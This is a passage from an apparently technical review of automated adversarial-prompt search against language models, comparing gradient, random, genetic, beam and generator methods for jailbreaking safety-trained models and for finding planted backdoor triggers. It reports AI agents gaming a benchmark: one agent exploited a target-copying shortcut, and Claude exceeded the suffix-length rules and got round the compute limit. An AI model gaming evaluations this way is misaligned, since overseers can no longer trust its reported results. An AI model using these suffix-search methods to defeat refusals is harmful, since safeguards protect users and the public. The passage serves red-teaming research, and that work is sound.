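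PEZ does much better when the target is an image. Wen and colleagues used it to search for prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture. For one picture, the prompt included "milkyway" and "campfire", its two main subjects. On one set of pictures, eight tokens found by PEZ gave an average similarity of 0.697, against 0.707 for a tool that used about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of keywords. This task leaves far more room for error than one that requires an exact 16-token text, because an image can be more or less similar to the original and many prompts will produce a good match.

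Later relaxations try to make the mixtures nearly single tokens before the forced choice. PGD (projected gradient descent), by Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, takes an ordinary gradient step and then corrects the weights so that they are at least zero and add up to 1. The correction sets many weights to exactly zero. A further correction limits how spread out the weights are, as measured by

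$$1-\sum_v \pi_{i,v}^2.$$

This is zero for a single token and about 0.49 for the mixture of "sun" and "tea". In the run that Geisler and colleagues plotted, the number of tokens with any weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to about 10. After every step, the program also takes the token with the most weight at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting string, and saves the best string so far.

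Given 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, PGD succeeded in 87% of cases, GCG in 83% and GBDA in 40%, judged by whether the replies contained refusal phrases. PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the computing time. Geisler and colleagues had tried 128 settings each for PGD and GBDA, but they halved GCG's usual number of candidates per step because memory was limited. The limit on spread may contribute little, because adding it lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01.

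Hu and colleagues' method, ADC (adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation), narrows each mixture as the search improves. The number of tokens that may keep any weight is

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model gets wrong}).$$

With ten wrong tokens, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. It falls to about 20 with three wrong tokens, between two and three with one, and 1 with none. By then each position holds a single token, so having to choose one token per position no longer loses any of the gain. Like PGD, ADC tests a string of real tokens at every step.

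Running sixteen ADC searches in parallel for up to 5,000 steps takes about 93% as much compute as one GCG run. ADC slows down when the loss is already low, so Hu and colleagues also combined it with GCG. They report that their approach beat GCG on three models with two thirds of the compute.

### A benchmark on random targets

Most of these comparisons come from people presenting a new method. *Claudini (2026)* made a broader comparison by implementing 33 earlier methods and giving each the same amount of computation, enough for roughly 290,000 forward passes through a model with seven billion parameters. Each method had to find 15 tokens that would make a model write ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary.

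A random target is harmless and its meaning doesn't help, so success depends on the search itself. The researchers therefore removed parts of the methods that only suppressed refusals. A method that does badly on random targets may still do well in the setting its inventors designed it for.

The researchers then tried to improve on the earlier methods in two ways. First, they used a program called Optuna to tune the numerical settings of the 25 best methods, trying 100 configurations for each method. Second, they let AI agents write new search programs. An agent could read the code and results of all the earlier methods, write a variant, run it on five training targets, check the loss and try again. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did this about 100 times, moving between three models.

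On the training targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, the best program it wrote reached an average loss of 0.12, compared with 1.70 for the best tuned method, though elsewhere the paper gives 1.41 for the best tuned trial. These losses appear to be averages per token, because guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens would give a total loss of 104 for ten tokens, and no method in the benchmark averaged more than 25. If so, a loss of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of about 30% for the whole ten-token target, and 1.70 to about one in 24 million.

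The next table gives average losses on targets that neither the agent nor the tuning program had used:

| | Five models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.21 | 11.98 | 10.86 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | 11.17 | 12.15 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 11.67 | 7.55 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 8.62 | 6.63 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 7.12 | 3.54 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 |
| I-GCG (a later version of GCG), tuned | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
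| Claude's best program | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 |

The 2023 ranking holds up well, with GCG far ahead of AutoPrompt, and AutoPrompt ahead of PEZ and GBDA. The researchers removed parts of the 2024 relaxations, and without those parts the relaxations match GCG on average but don't beat it. Four methods that use no gradients had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, so the gradient helps a great deal on this task.

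Tuning improved results about as much as inventing new methods did. Tuning the original GCG brings its average loss to 3.26, close to the 3.23 of the best untuned earlier method, another variant of I-GCG. The researchers conclude that anyone presenting a new attack should compare it with tuned versions of the old ones. But tuning can also overfit. Optuna was run only on Qwen, and the settings it chose for ADC raised ADC's average loss over the five models from 4.47 to 6.03.

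Claude's best program has a large lead on Qwen, the model most favourable to the agent and the source of the headline figures, 0.12 against 1.70. It doesn't lead on every model. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG beats every agent-written program in the comparison, even though the agent ran more than 40 of its experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, the original ADC has a loss of 0.27, and no agent-written program gets below 0.67.

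### What the agents did

The agents mostly recombined existing methods. Claude's sixth program combined ADC with a known trick for rescaling gradients inside the model and already beat the best tuned method. A later program merged this one with another variant of ADC, and dozens of adjustments to its settings led to the winning program. The few new ideas were mainly ways to make progress again once the loss had stopped falling, such as replacing some tokens at random. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm.

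This depended on the earlier methods. When Claude started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. It reached 2.12 partly by using a published method it found online, which pre-screens swaps with a small model. GPT-5.5 did worse, with a loss of 6.03 in the same situation and 1.06 with the full collection. Among the other agents, Kimi K2.6 roughly matched Claude, while GLM-5.1 did worse than the best tuned method.

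Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 had also written a program that took a shortcut by putting the ten-token target into the 15-token starting suffix. The program reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any genuine search. The researchers had known that a suffix could succeed by asking the model to repeat the target, but no other agent used this. Although the shortcut broke no rule, it is useless for finding prompts whose wording nobody knows in advance. The researchers told the agent not to use it and left the result out of their main comparison.

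In a separate run, Claude gamed the evaluation while developing attacks on a safety filter. After about 95 versions, it ran out of real improvements and began to lower the training loss in other ways. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and began each run from the best suffix of the previous one, which got around the limit on computation. The training loss fell sharply, but these versions did poorly on held-out requests.

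The agents' programs that didn't use such tricks also did better than earlier methods against models built or trained to resist attacks.

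## Random search and genetic algorithms

A program without access to gradients can still search if it can score the strings it tries. It has no estimate of which swap will help, so it changes strings at random and uses the scores to decide which changes to keep.

### Random search

Random search works on one string at a time:

1. Pick a position at random and put random tokens there.
2. Score the new string.
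3. Keep it if the score improved. Otherwise go back to the old string.

In the weather example, "tea lamp" has eight possible single-token swaps, and random search is equally likely to try any of them. GCG used the gradient to rule out four. With a real vocabulary, GCG rules out nearly all the swaps, so random search wastes far more of its tests. The methods without gradients did much worse than GCG in the *Claudini* benchmark.

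Random search accepts only improvements, so it can also get stuck on a string that changing any single token would not improve, even if changing two together would. The usual remedies are to change several tokens at once and to restart from a different string. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) did both in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, changing a few neighbouring tokens of a 25-token suffix at each step, for up to 10,000 steps and up to ten restarts. They scored each suffix by the log-probability that the reply would begin with a particular agreeable word.

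They combined the suffix with a long hand-written prompt, so the search accounts for only part of their results. On Llama 2 7B, the hand-written prompt alone worked on none of 50 harmful requests, and adding random search raised this to about half. Success rose to 100% when each search began from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. On Gemma 7B, the three figures were 20%, 84% and 100%. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the same prompt worked on 8% of requests and adding the search raised this to only 12%, while a different hand-written prompt worked on 90% without any search. GPT-4 scored the replies, and only the top score counted as success. All of these models are now at least two years old.

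An even simpler method is to draw many strings at random and keep the best one, without improving any of them. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) proposes this as a baseline for ordinary tasks, with tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary regardless of the task. This baseline is a useful control for every method in this section. For example, if the best of 1,000 random strings does as well as the best of 1,000 evolved ones, evolving the strings did not help.

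### What the search has to see

Andriushchenko and colleagues could run their search on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Anthropic's interface returned only text, so they couldn't search on the Claude models and had to try suffixes they had found on GPT-4.

Token probabilities show small improvements that are hard to detect from text alone. Suppose a swap raises the probability of the target's first token from 0.001 to 0.002 (invented numbers). With token probabilities, one query for each string shows that the loss has fallen by 0.69. With text alone, the researcher has to collect many replies and count how often the target token appears. It takes about 12,000 replies to each string for the difference between the two counts to reach twice its standard error.

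If the interface returns only text and always picks the most likely token, two strings can produce the same refusal every time, even if one makes the target token more likely than the other does. A score based on whether the target appears stays flat until some string makes it the most likely token. Text-only searches therefore need a score that changes gradually, such as how closely the whole reply resembles an example of the desired reply. This similarity predicts success less reliably than the target's probability does.

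Probabilities from a commercial interface can also be noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with random token sampling turned off, and the reported probability of the most likely token varied between about 52% and 58%. A gain of two points during a search could therefore come from a better string or from noise. They found that random search still worked, but less well.

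Some newer systems return probabilities that such a search can use as scores. Jev, a commercial model, answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each permitted answer, and writes no text. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) used those probabilities to search for suffixes that would turn a correct "yes" into "no", for example on whether a news story was about sport. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes.

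### The parts of a genetic algorithm

Random search improves one string. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of them and combines the better ones. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used a standard version, with these parts:

- **Initial population.** The program draws 10, 20 or 30 strings of random tokens.
- **Fitness.** It scores each string. Lapid and colleagues turned the model's reply and a target reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how similar the lists were.
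- **Selection.** It picks two strings at random and makes the fitter one a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents.
- **Crossover.** It cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps everything after the cut, which gives two children.
- **Mutation.** It replaces some of the children's tokens with random ones. Other programs also insert or delete tokens, and some searches shorten a prompt by deletion alone.
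- **Elitism.** It copies the best fifth of the population into the next generation unchanged, so the best fitness found so far can't be lost unless the score itself is noisy.

The children and the copied strings form the next generation, and the program repeats the cycle.

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, with a four-token string placed after each review. Fitness is the number of reviews out of 100 that the model gets right. The numbers and the rules behind them are invented. With a useless string, the model gets 50 right. The word "review" adds 10 and "verdict" adds 8, in any position. "Thumbs" followed directly by "up" adds 12, but otherwise neither word helps.

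| | String | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | review tea lamp blue | 60 |
| B | cloud lamp verdict tea | 58 |
| C | tea thumbs up lamp | 62 |
| D | blue cloud tea lamp | 50 |

Elitism copies C, the best string, into the next generation. Selection then draws a random pair of different strings, and the fitter one becomes a parent. C wins every pair it is in, so it has a one in two chance of being chosen. A has a one in three chance, B one in six, and D none. Some programs instead choose parents with probability proportional to fitness. Here that would give C a 27% chance and D a 22% chance, so the best string would be only slightly more likely to be chosen than the worst.

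Suppose selection pairs A with B, and the cut falls after the second token. The first half of A and the second half of B make "review tea verdict tea", which has both helpful words and scores 68, more than any string in the first generation. Mutation could have made the same improvement by putting "verdict" into one of A's three useless positions. With the eight words of this example, a single random replacement does that about one time in nine. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it does so about one time in 43,000. Crossover avoids this search because B already contains the word.

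Selection also pairs C with A, and the cut again falls after the second token. The children are "tea thumbs lamp blue", which scores 50, and "review tea up lamp", which scores 60. The cut has separated "thumbs" from "up", so neither child keeps any of the 12 points that made C the best parent. Mutation then changes "lamp" to "blue" in the second child without affecting its score.

The program needs only three children, so it discards the fourth, "cloud lamp lamp blue". The new generation scores 62, 68, 50 and 60. Its average is 60, up from 57.5, and its best score is six points higher. Because elitism kept C, a later cut in a different place could still combine "thumbs up" with "review".

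### Whether good strings contain reusable parts

Crossover helps only if part of a good string remains useful inside another string. The example guaranteed this for "review" and "verdict" by giving them a fixed value wherever they stood. For tokens that work only together, the outcome depends on the distance between them. If two such tokens are $d$ positions apart in a string of $k$ tokens, a single random cut separates them with probability

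$$\frac{d}{k-1}.$$

When crossover cuts a 20-token string at one random point, it separates neighbouring tokens about 5% of the time and tokens ten positions apart about 53% of the time. If a suffix depends on many tokens spread over its whole length, almost any cut will damage it, and crossover then amounts to a very large mutation.

One way to find out how often this happens is to use an evolution strategy, which keeps the best strings and makes new ones by mutation alone, without crossover. Sun and Karafili compared an evolution strategy with a genetic algorithm in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models* (2026). The genetic algorithm had a population of 10 and the evolution strategy one of 14, and each ran for at most eight generations per input. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

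| Target model | Unchanged input | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| Llama 2 7B with system prompt | 0.9% | 23.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B with system prompt | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 7B with system prompt | 19.9% | 100% | 100% |

The evolution strategy did at least as well on every row of the table. It also tried more prompts per generation and mutated them more heavily, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of crossover. Still, the conditions favoured crossover. Each prompt was a hand-written template with a block of irrelevant text on either side. Crossover swapped these three blocks whole, and they should have been reusable if any parts of a prompt were.

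Much of the success in the table probably came from the templates, which other people had already found to work. On the weaker models, many searches stopped within the first few generations. Sun and Karafili compared their prompts with unchanged inputs, but not with random strings or with templates that hadn't been evolved, so we can't tell from their results how much the evolution helped.

In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell measured the hit rate of each way of making a new prompt. They evolved whole questions to make Llama 3.1 8B give toxic replies, starting from 100 questions and running 50 generations, and repeated the experiment ten times. A language model made most of the changes. A new prompt counted as a hit if it joined the top group of prompts. The two kinds of crossover had the lowest hit rates, at about 2%, compared with 6.3% for replacing a word with its opposite and 5.9% for replacing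 a word with a synonym.

That figure is per attempt, and many attempts produced a duplicate or no usable question. The crossover that joined similar sentences from two parents seldom produced a valid new prompt, but 8.7% of those it did produce were hits, the second-highest rate of the twelve methods. With all twelve methods, the average child scored lower than its parent or parents, so progress came from selection keeping the occasional good child.

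Liu and colleagues didn't use crossover. Their program kept the 16 best suffixes and made 64 new ones at a time, each by making one to three small edits to a single parent. They barred words that named the subject of the question, so the suffixes couldn't succeed by changing the right answer. The program used ten documents from a dataset to find a suffix, then tested it on documents not used in the search. On ten ordinary classification datasets, one suffix per dataset changed between 10% and 67% of correct answers. The starting text, before any search, changed 7% on one dataset and none on the other nine, and a neutral note changed none. The search clearly made the suffixes effective, and it needed only mutation and selection.

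### Greedy search on long prompts

A genetic algorithm normally scores a whole generation before it uses any of the results. In *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts*, Hsieh, Si and colleagues (2023) tested whether using each result immediately would work better. They used eight reasoning tasks with hand-written prompts of roughly 400 to 750 words, which a language model rephrased one sentence at a time. Each method could evaluate 50 prompts.

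Their plain greedy search kept one prompt and replaced it whenever a change raised the training score. The beam version kept the best four prompts, picked one of them at random, changed it, and updated the four after each change. The genetic algorithm also kept four, but made eight new prompts by mutation and crossover before each update.

Averaged over three runs, greedy search with a beam beat both plain greedy search and the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm improved most slowly at the start. With 50 evaluations and eight new prompts per generation, it could run for only about six generations. The starting prompts were already good, so most early changes made them worse, and the genetic algorithm used many of its evaluations on poor prompts. The beam search could build on a good change at the next step. When a small training set made a bad change look good, it also recovered better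 than plain greedy search, because the earlier prompts were still among the four it kept.

On test questions, the original prompts averaged 55.3%, the genetic algorithm's 57.6% and the plain greedy search's 59.3%. The paper's headline figure of 63.5% comes from a version of the beam search that also learns from past changes which sentences to rephrase and how, so it overstates the benefit of the beam alone. Hsieh and colleagues tested small budgets and good starting prompts. The ranking might differ in a search that runs for thousands of evaluations, which gives a population more time to improve, or that starts from random tokens, which are much worse than a hand-written prompt.

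### Success rates without a random-string control

Open Sesame (Lapid and colleagues, 2023) reported some of the highest success rates for evolved nonsense strings. The researchers evolved suffixes of 20, 40 or 60 tokens against Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B for 100 generations, looking for one suffix that would work on any request. They scored each suffix on 50 randomly chosen requests, so a run took 50,000 to 150,000 queries. Averaged over the settings, the suffixes worked on about 98% of held-out AdvBench requests for Llama 2 and 95% for Vicuna, compared with 16.3% for Llama 2 and 0.6% for Vicuna without a suffix.

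The evolved tokens may not have achieved all of this. The smallest runs tested at most 1,000 suffixes, all descended from ten random ones, and did about as well as runs three times the size. GCG tests 256,000 suffixes, guided by gradients, and Zou and colleagues' best success rate on new requests to Llama 2 was 84%. It would be surprising if a search with so little information and so few trials really did better.

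The measure of success was also lenient. A reply counted if it began with the target opening and contained none of five refusal phrases. The prompt told the model to begin with that opening if it knew the answer, so the measure partly tested whether the model followed an explicit instruction. One example reply from Lapid and colleagues begins with the target opening and then turns to advice on pest control.

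Lapid and colleagues report no control using random suffixes of the same length, which would largely settle how much evolving the suffixes helped. If random suffixes had succeeded 60% of the time, for example, evolution would have added far less than the comparison with no suffix suggests.

*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar method and found much smaller effects. The researchers evolved ten suffixes for 100 generations and scored each on 20 requests, using about 20,000 queries in all. Suffixes scored higher when the replies resembled a compliant target and differed from a typical refusal. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the success rate rose from 5.96% without a suffix to 17.76% with one evolved on that model. On Qwen 2.5 3B, it was 92.88% without a suffix and 91.63% with one. The paper describes this Qwen as a base model without instruction tuning, so there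 were few refusals for a suffix to overcome.

Even the rise on Llama is hard to attribute to evolution. Anifer and colleagues compared requests with their suffixes only to requests with no suffix. They used the same similarity score to guide the search and to judge the result, and their final test included the requests they had used in the search. The rate for Llama varied between about 12% and 20% depending on the settings, and was lowest for suffixes of random tokens and highest for suffixes that began as readable sentences.

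Nearly all the models that these genetic algorithms attacked have eight billion parameters or fewer, and several date from 2023. Results on Vicuna are weak evidence about current models, because almost any method could easily overcome its refusals. Sun and Karafili's success rates on Llama 2, which rose from 0.9% to 30.3% at best with a system prompt, are better evidence of what a genetic algorithm can do against a model that usually refuses. In their comparison, AutoDAN, a genetic search that scores prompts by the target model's token probabilities, reached 61.3% on the same model. This fits the expectation that better information makes the search more efficient. However, the figures for their own method are identical to those from a different set of inputs, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same inputs.

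### Searching for planted triggers

Random search did much better in a 2024 competition, where contestants could work out beforehand which tokens were worth trying. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama 2 7B that the organisers trained to refuse harmful requests and then to comply whenever a request ended with a secret string, different for each copy. For each copy, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving more harmful ones lower scores.

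This experiment included random strings as a control. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.6 with no string, 4.2 with random strings and −36.4 with the planted strings. Random strings alone therefore produced about 17% of the drop seen with the planted strings. Their effect was largest on the first model, where the average fell from 2.78 to −0.50. If the planted strings had been compared only with no string, the part of the drop that random strings also produce would have been attributed to the search.

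Plain random search was inefficient because a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens gives about $3.4\times 10^{22}$ five-token strings alone. The winning team reduced the candidate pool by comparing the models' embeddings. All five models had started from the same weights, and the tokens of each model's secret string appeared unusually often in its training data, so the embeddings of those tokens should have moved further than most. The team listed the tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and each of the others, and kept only those on every list.

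This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. A pool of 62 gives about 916 million five-token strings, still too many to test. But only 305 strings differ from any given string by one token, down from 160,000, so random search can try most of the swaps at each stage. The program replaced one random token at a time and kept the change if the average score fell.

Andriushchenko and colleagues, who were on the winning team, later reported that in their tests this method alone gave a total of −30.2 across the five scores. The second-placed entry had −29.2 and the third −19.9. The team's official winning total was lower still, at −33.4, because on some models the team also used gradients to choose the pool. One string found that way made a model's answers more harmful than the planted string did, though the two strings shared no tokens.

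The third-placed entry was a genetic algorithm that kept the five best strings and made new ones by splitting, merging and shuffling them. It also ran GCG on them, and Rando and colleagues report that this step produced the largest improvements.

The winning search itself needed only scores, but building its pool required the weights of several models with a common origin. The organisers note that someone checking a real model for planted strings is unlikely to have those models' weights.

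## Letting a language model propose the tokens

GCG and the genetic algorithms start from the whole vocabulary, and most of the strings they try read as gibberish. A search can instead use a language model's next-token probabilities to narrow the candidates to tokens that plausibly continue the text. Most of the experiments described below date from 2024 and tested attacks on models released in 2023 or 2024, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the success rates, which are out of date.

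### A smaller pool

Suppose a search considers only the 15 tokens that a model finds most likely at each of 20 positions. The number of possible strings is then

$$15^{20}\approx 3.3\times 10^{23},$$

compared with $1.3\times 10^{90}$ for the whole vocabulary. The 15 tokens depend on the ones before them, so the program has to work them out as it builds each string.

This pool is still far too large to test in full. GCG's 256,000 tests would cover about one string in $10^{18}$. Restricting the search to this pool saves trials only if strings that resemble ordinary text are more likely to work than strings that don't. If one string in a trillion works both inside the pool and outside it, a random draw is equally likely to succeed in either.

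The more certain gain is readability, which makes a string harder for a person to notice, or for a filter that looks for surprising text. However, the search never tries a string containing even one token to which the model assigns a low probability, no matter how well the string would work. If each token of a working 20-token string had a 90% chance of being among the 15 proposed (an invented figure), the whole string would be in the pool only 12% of the time. In the weather example, GCG found "tea warm". Few people would follow "Describe today's weather" with "tea", so a restricted search would probably never test that suffix.

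A longer list recovers some of these strings. With 1,000 tokens per position, the pool grows to $10^{60}$ strings, but many of them are hard to read.

### Beam search

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, a search that writes a suffix from left to right. It keeps a small set of unfinished suffixes, called the beam. At each step, it draws several next tokens for each one from the target model's own probabilities, scores all the extended suffixes, and keeps the best. The score ranks suffixes in the same order as the loss on an affirmative target string.

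For the weather request, suppose the beam holds two suffixes, "in" and "and", and the program draws two tokens to extend each. It might get "in Rome", "in detail", "and temperature" and "and humidity". If their losses are 1.9, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.3 (invented numbers), the program keeps the two with the lowest losses, "in Rome" and "and temperature", and extends both again.

In the widest version that Sadasivan and colleagues plotted, the beam holds 15 suffixes and the program draws 15 possible next tokens for each, so it scores 225 candidates per step. Building a 40-token suffix means scoring about 8,800 candidates, compared with 256,000 for a GCG run. BEAST never changes an earlier token, so a poor beginning stays in the suffix. It needs no gradients, but it needs the probabilities of tokens in the middle of the user's message, which commercial chat interfaces don't normally provide.

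The table gives success rates with one or two minutes per request on one graphics card:

| | No suffix | BEAST, 1 min | GCG, 1 min | BEAST, 2 min | GCG, 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 58% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 26% | 93% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 72% | 87% | 82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 9% | 1% | 12% | 7% |

An attack counted as a success if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase. This test is lenient, but people who read 50 of Vicuna-7B's replies judged that 96% gave the harmful information.

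BEAST is clearly faster than GCG on Vicuna, but its lead on the 7B model falls from 31 points after one minute to four after two. It rarely works on Llama 2. Readable strings that overcome Llama 2's refusals may be rare, or the search may be too short to find them. GCG can use extra time to keep revising its suffix, while BEAST can only widen its beam or start again.

Sadasivan and colleagues report that widening the beam raises the success rate but also makes the prompts less readable. With a wider beam, the program draws more tokens at each step, including less likely ones, which may score better. A filter that rejected any prompt more surprising than the most surprising unmodified request cut BEAST's success on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70% after one minute and from 96% to 70% after two, so the second minute did not help against the filter.

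### The economics of pre-screening

A language model that takes little compute to run can also help by scoring candidates before a more compute-intensive model does. The candidates can come from anywhere, including GCG's gradient shortlist, so they needn't be readable.

Suppose the program has 512 candidates, and scoring one on a small model takes 2% as much computation as scoring it on the target model. If one target evaluation is one unit of computation, scoring every candidate on the target takes 512 units. Scoring them all on the small model takes about 10 units, and scoring the best 64 on the target takes another 64, for a total of about 74. The program avoids 448 target evaluations and uses about a seventh of the computation.

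Some good candidates, here the ten of the 512 with the lowest losses on the target, will fail the screening. The number that pass depends on how well the two models' rankings agree. The table assumes that both models' losses follow bell curves, and measures agreement by a correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. All the numbers are invented or follow from these assumptions.

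| Agreement | Good candidates kept | Good candidates missed | Chance of keeping the very best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 9 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 2 or 3 | 7 or 8 | 29% |
| 0.5 | about 5 | about 5 | 66% |
| 0.8 | about 9 | about 1 | 97% |

Even moderate agreement helps. At 0.5, the program misses half the good candidates, but it needs only one per step, and it can run seven steps with the compute that one would otherwise take. At zero agreement, using the small model is no better than picking 64 candidates at random.

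### Probe sampling

The agreement may change during a search. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, therefore measured it at every step. Their program draws 512 candidates as GCG does and scores all of them on a small draft model, usually GPT-2. Meanwhile the target model scores 32 of them, chosen at random. The program compares the two rankings of these 32 using Spearman's correlation,

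$$\alpha = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)},$$

where $k$ is 32 and $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. It then sends the draft model's best $(1-\alpha)\times 512/8$ candidates to the target and chooses the best candidate that the target has scored.

The average agreement with GPT-2 was 0.45, which lets about 35 candidates through. With the 32 random ones, the target scores at most 67 candidates instead of 512. (The paper prints a 3 where the formula above has a 6, but its code uses the standard version. If the 0.45 came from the printed formula, it would mean that the rankings hardly agreed at all.)

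On Llama 2, a step took 2.6 seconds instead of 9.2, so 500 steps took about 22 minutes instead of 77. The method also sped up searches for ordinary tasks. AutoPrompt's search on film reviews took 127 seconds instead of 228, and accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 90.6%. On school maths problems, APE, which searches over whole instructions, ran about twice as fast with similar accuracy.

The screened search also succeeded more often than plain GCG on Llama 2, on 81% of requests compared with 69%, counting any reply without refusal phrases as a success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the imperfect screening adds useful randomness, but one of their own checks casts doubt on this. When the target scored all 512 candidates, the program should have made the same choices as plain GCG, yet it succeeded on 87% of a separate set of requests, compared with 66% for plain GCG. Something else must have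 differed between the two programs, so only the gain in speed is convincing.

Higher measured agreement with Llama 2 didn't make a draft model better. Of the seven tested, Flan-T5 had the highest average agreement (0.61) and the lowest success rate (57%), while Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement (0.35) and the highest success rate (91%). The formula may be partly responsible, because it keeps fewer candidates when agreement is higher, about 25 for Flan-T5 and 42 for Sheared-LLaMA. The correlation also gives the order of the bad candidates as much weight as the order of the good ones, although the search only needs the good ones.

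### A local proxy for a commercial model

Pre-screening saves more when every evaluation costs money. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI offered only through an interface. Their program makes 8,192 random one-token changes to the best string it has not yet explored, scores them on a local model (the proxy), and sends the best 32 to OpenAI. The proxy was Mistral 7B without any refusal training. The lack of refusals didn't matter because the proxy only had to help rank candidates by how probable they made a given text.

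The aim was to make the model write a given text word for word. The search succeeded on 79.6% of 574 texts for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. Much of this success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the target text and already worked for 28% of the texts before any search. When the search started from random tokens instead, it succeeded on only two of the first 20 texts. Starting from the target text makes the search look more powerful than it is, and *Claudini* excluded this shortcut from its main comparison.

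Tests on open models measure the proxy's contribution more cleanly. In these tests, the proxy supplied the gradients for GCG's shortlist, and the target computed the exact losses. With Vicuna-13B as the proxy and Vicuna-7B as the target, the search produced the exact text in 39% of cases, whereas strings optimised on the 13B model alone never worked on the 7B model. When Vicuna-7B supplied its own gradients, the success rate roughly doubled to 79%.

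Hayase and colleagues also tried a search without a proxy or gradients. It tests one random token at each position, finds the position where the loss fell most, and tries more random tokens there. On Vicuna-7B, it needed about 30% fewer evaluations than GCG to reach the same success rate. A proxy-based search should therefore have to outperform this method as well as GCG. The result is hard to reconcile with *Claudini*, where gradient-free methods did far worse than GCG, although that benchmark used random tokens as targets.

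The attack on OpenAI's model depended on token probabilities from the interface. OpenAI changed the interface in March 2024, which made those probabilities much more expensive to obtain.

### Training a generator

BEAST and the pre-screening methods run a new search for each request. A generator is a language model trained on earlier successful suffixes, so it can write new ones in seconds.

Liao and Sun (2024) trained a suffix generator, AmpleGCG, on suffixes from GCG runs. GCG normally reports only the suffix with the lowest loss, but they tested all the others and found that many with higher losses also worked. On 30 requests to Llama 2, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20%, while at least one suffix from the run worked for 77%. To build the generator, they fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on 318 requests, each paired with suffixes that had worked for it. AmpleGCG writes 200 suffixes for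 a new request in about four seconds.

They compared it with GCG on 100 requests to Llama 2:

| | Suffixes tried per request | Success | Time for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| The same searches, all suffixes kept | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one search over many requests | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| The same search, best suffix of each step kept | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
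| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The top two rows are unfair to GCG. Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests because separate GCG searches had already failed on them. The fourth row is a fairer comparison, and AmpleGCG's lead there is modest.

Pretraining on ordinary text helped a model generate AmpleGCG's suffixes, even though they are as unreadable as GCG's. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one generator from a pretrained base model and another from random weights. With 100 suffixes per request, the pretrained generator succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 78%. Training on all the successful suffixes instead of a sample raised the pretrained generator's rate to 96%, and removing more of the suffixes wrongly counted as successful raised it to 99%. With a second, stricter judge and different test requests, the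 improved generator succeeded on 90% and the original on 81%. On GPT-4, with 200 suffixes per request, the improved generator succeeded on 12% of requests and the original on 6%.

Other generators are designed to produce readable suffixes. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) alternates between searching for suffixes that work and fine-tuning the generator on them. The search uses no gradients from the target, and Paulus and colleagues report that the trained generator is about 800 times faster than earlier optimisation methods. Kumar and colleagues found that AdvPrompter succeeded on 4% of requests to GPT-4o, while their own unreadable suffixes succeeded on 18%. This fits the idea that readability makes suffixes less effective, although the two generators also differ in other ways.

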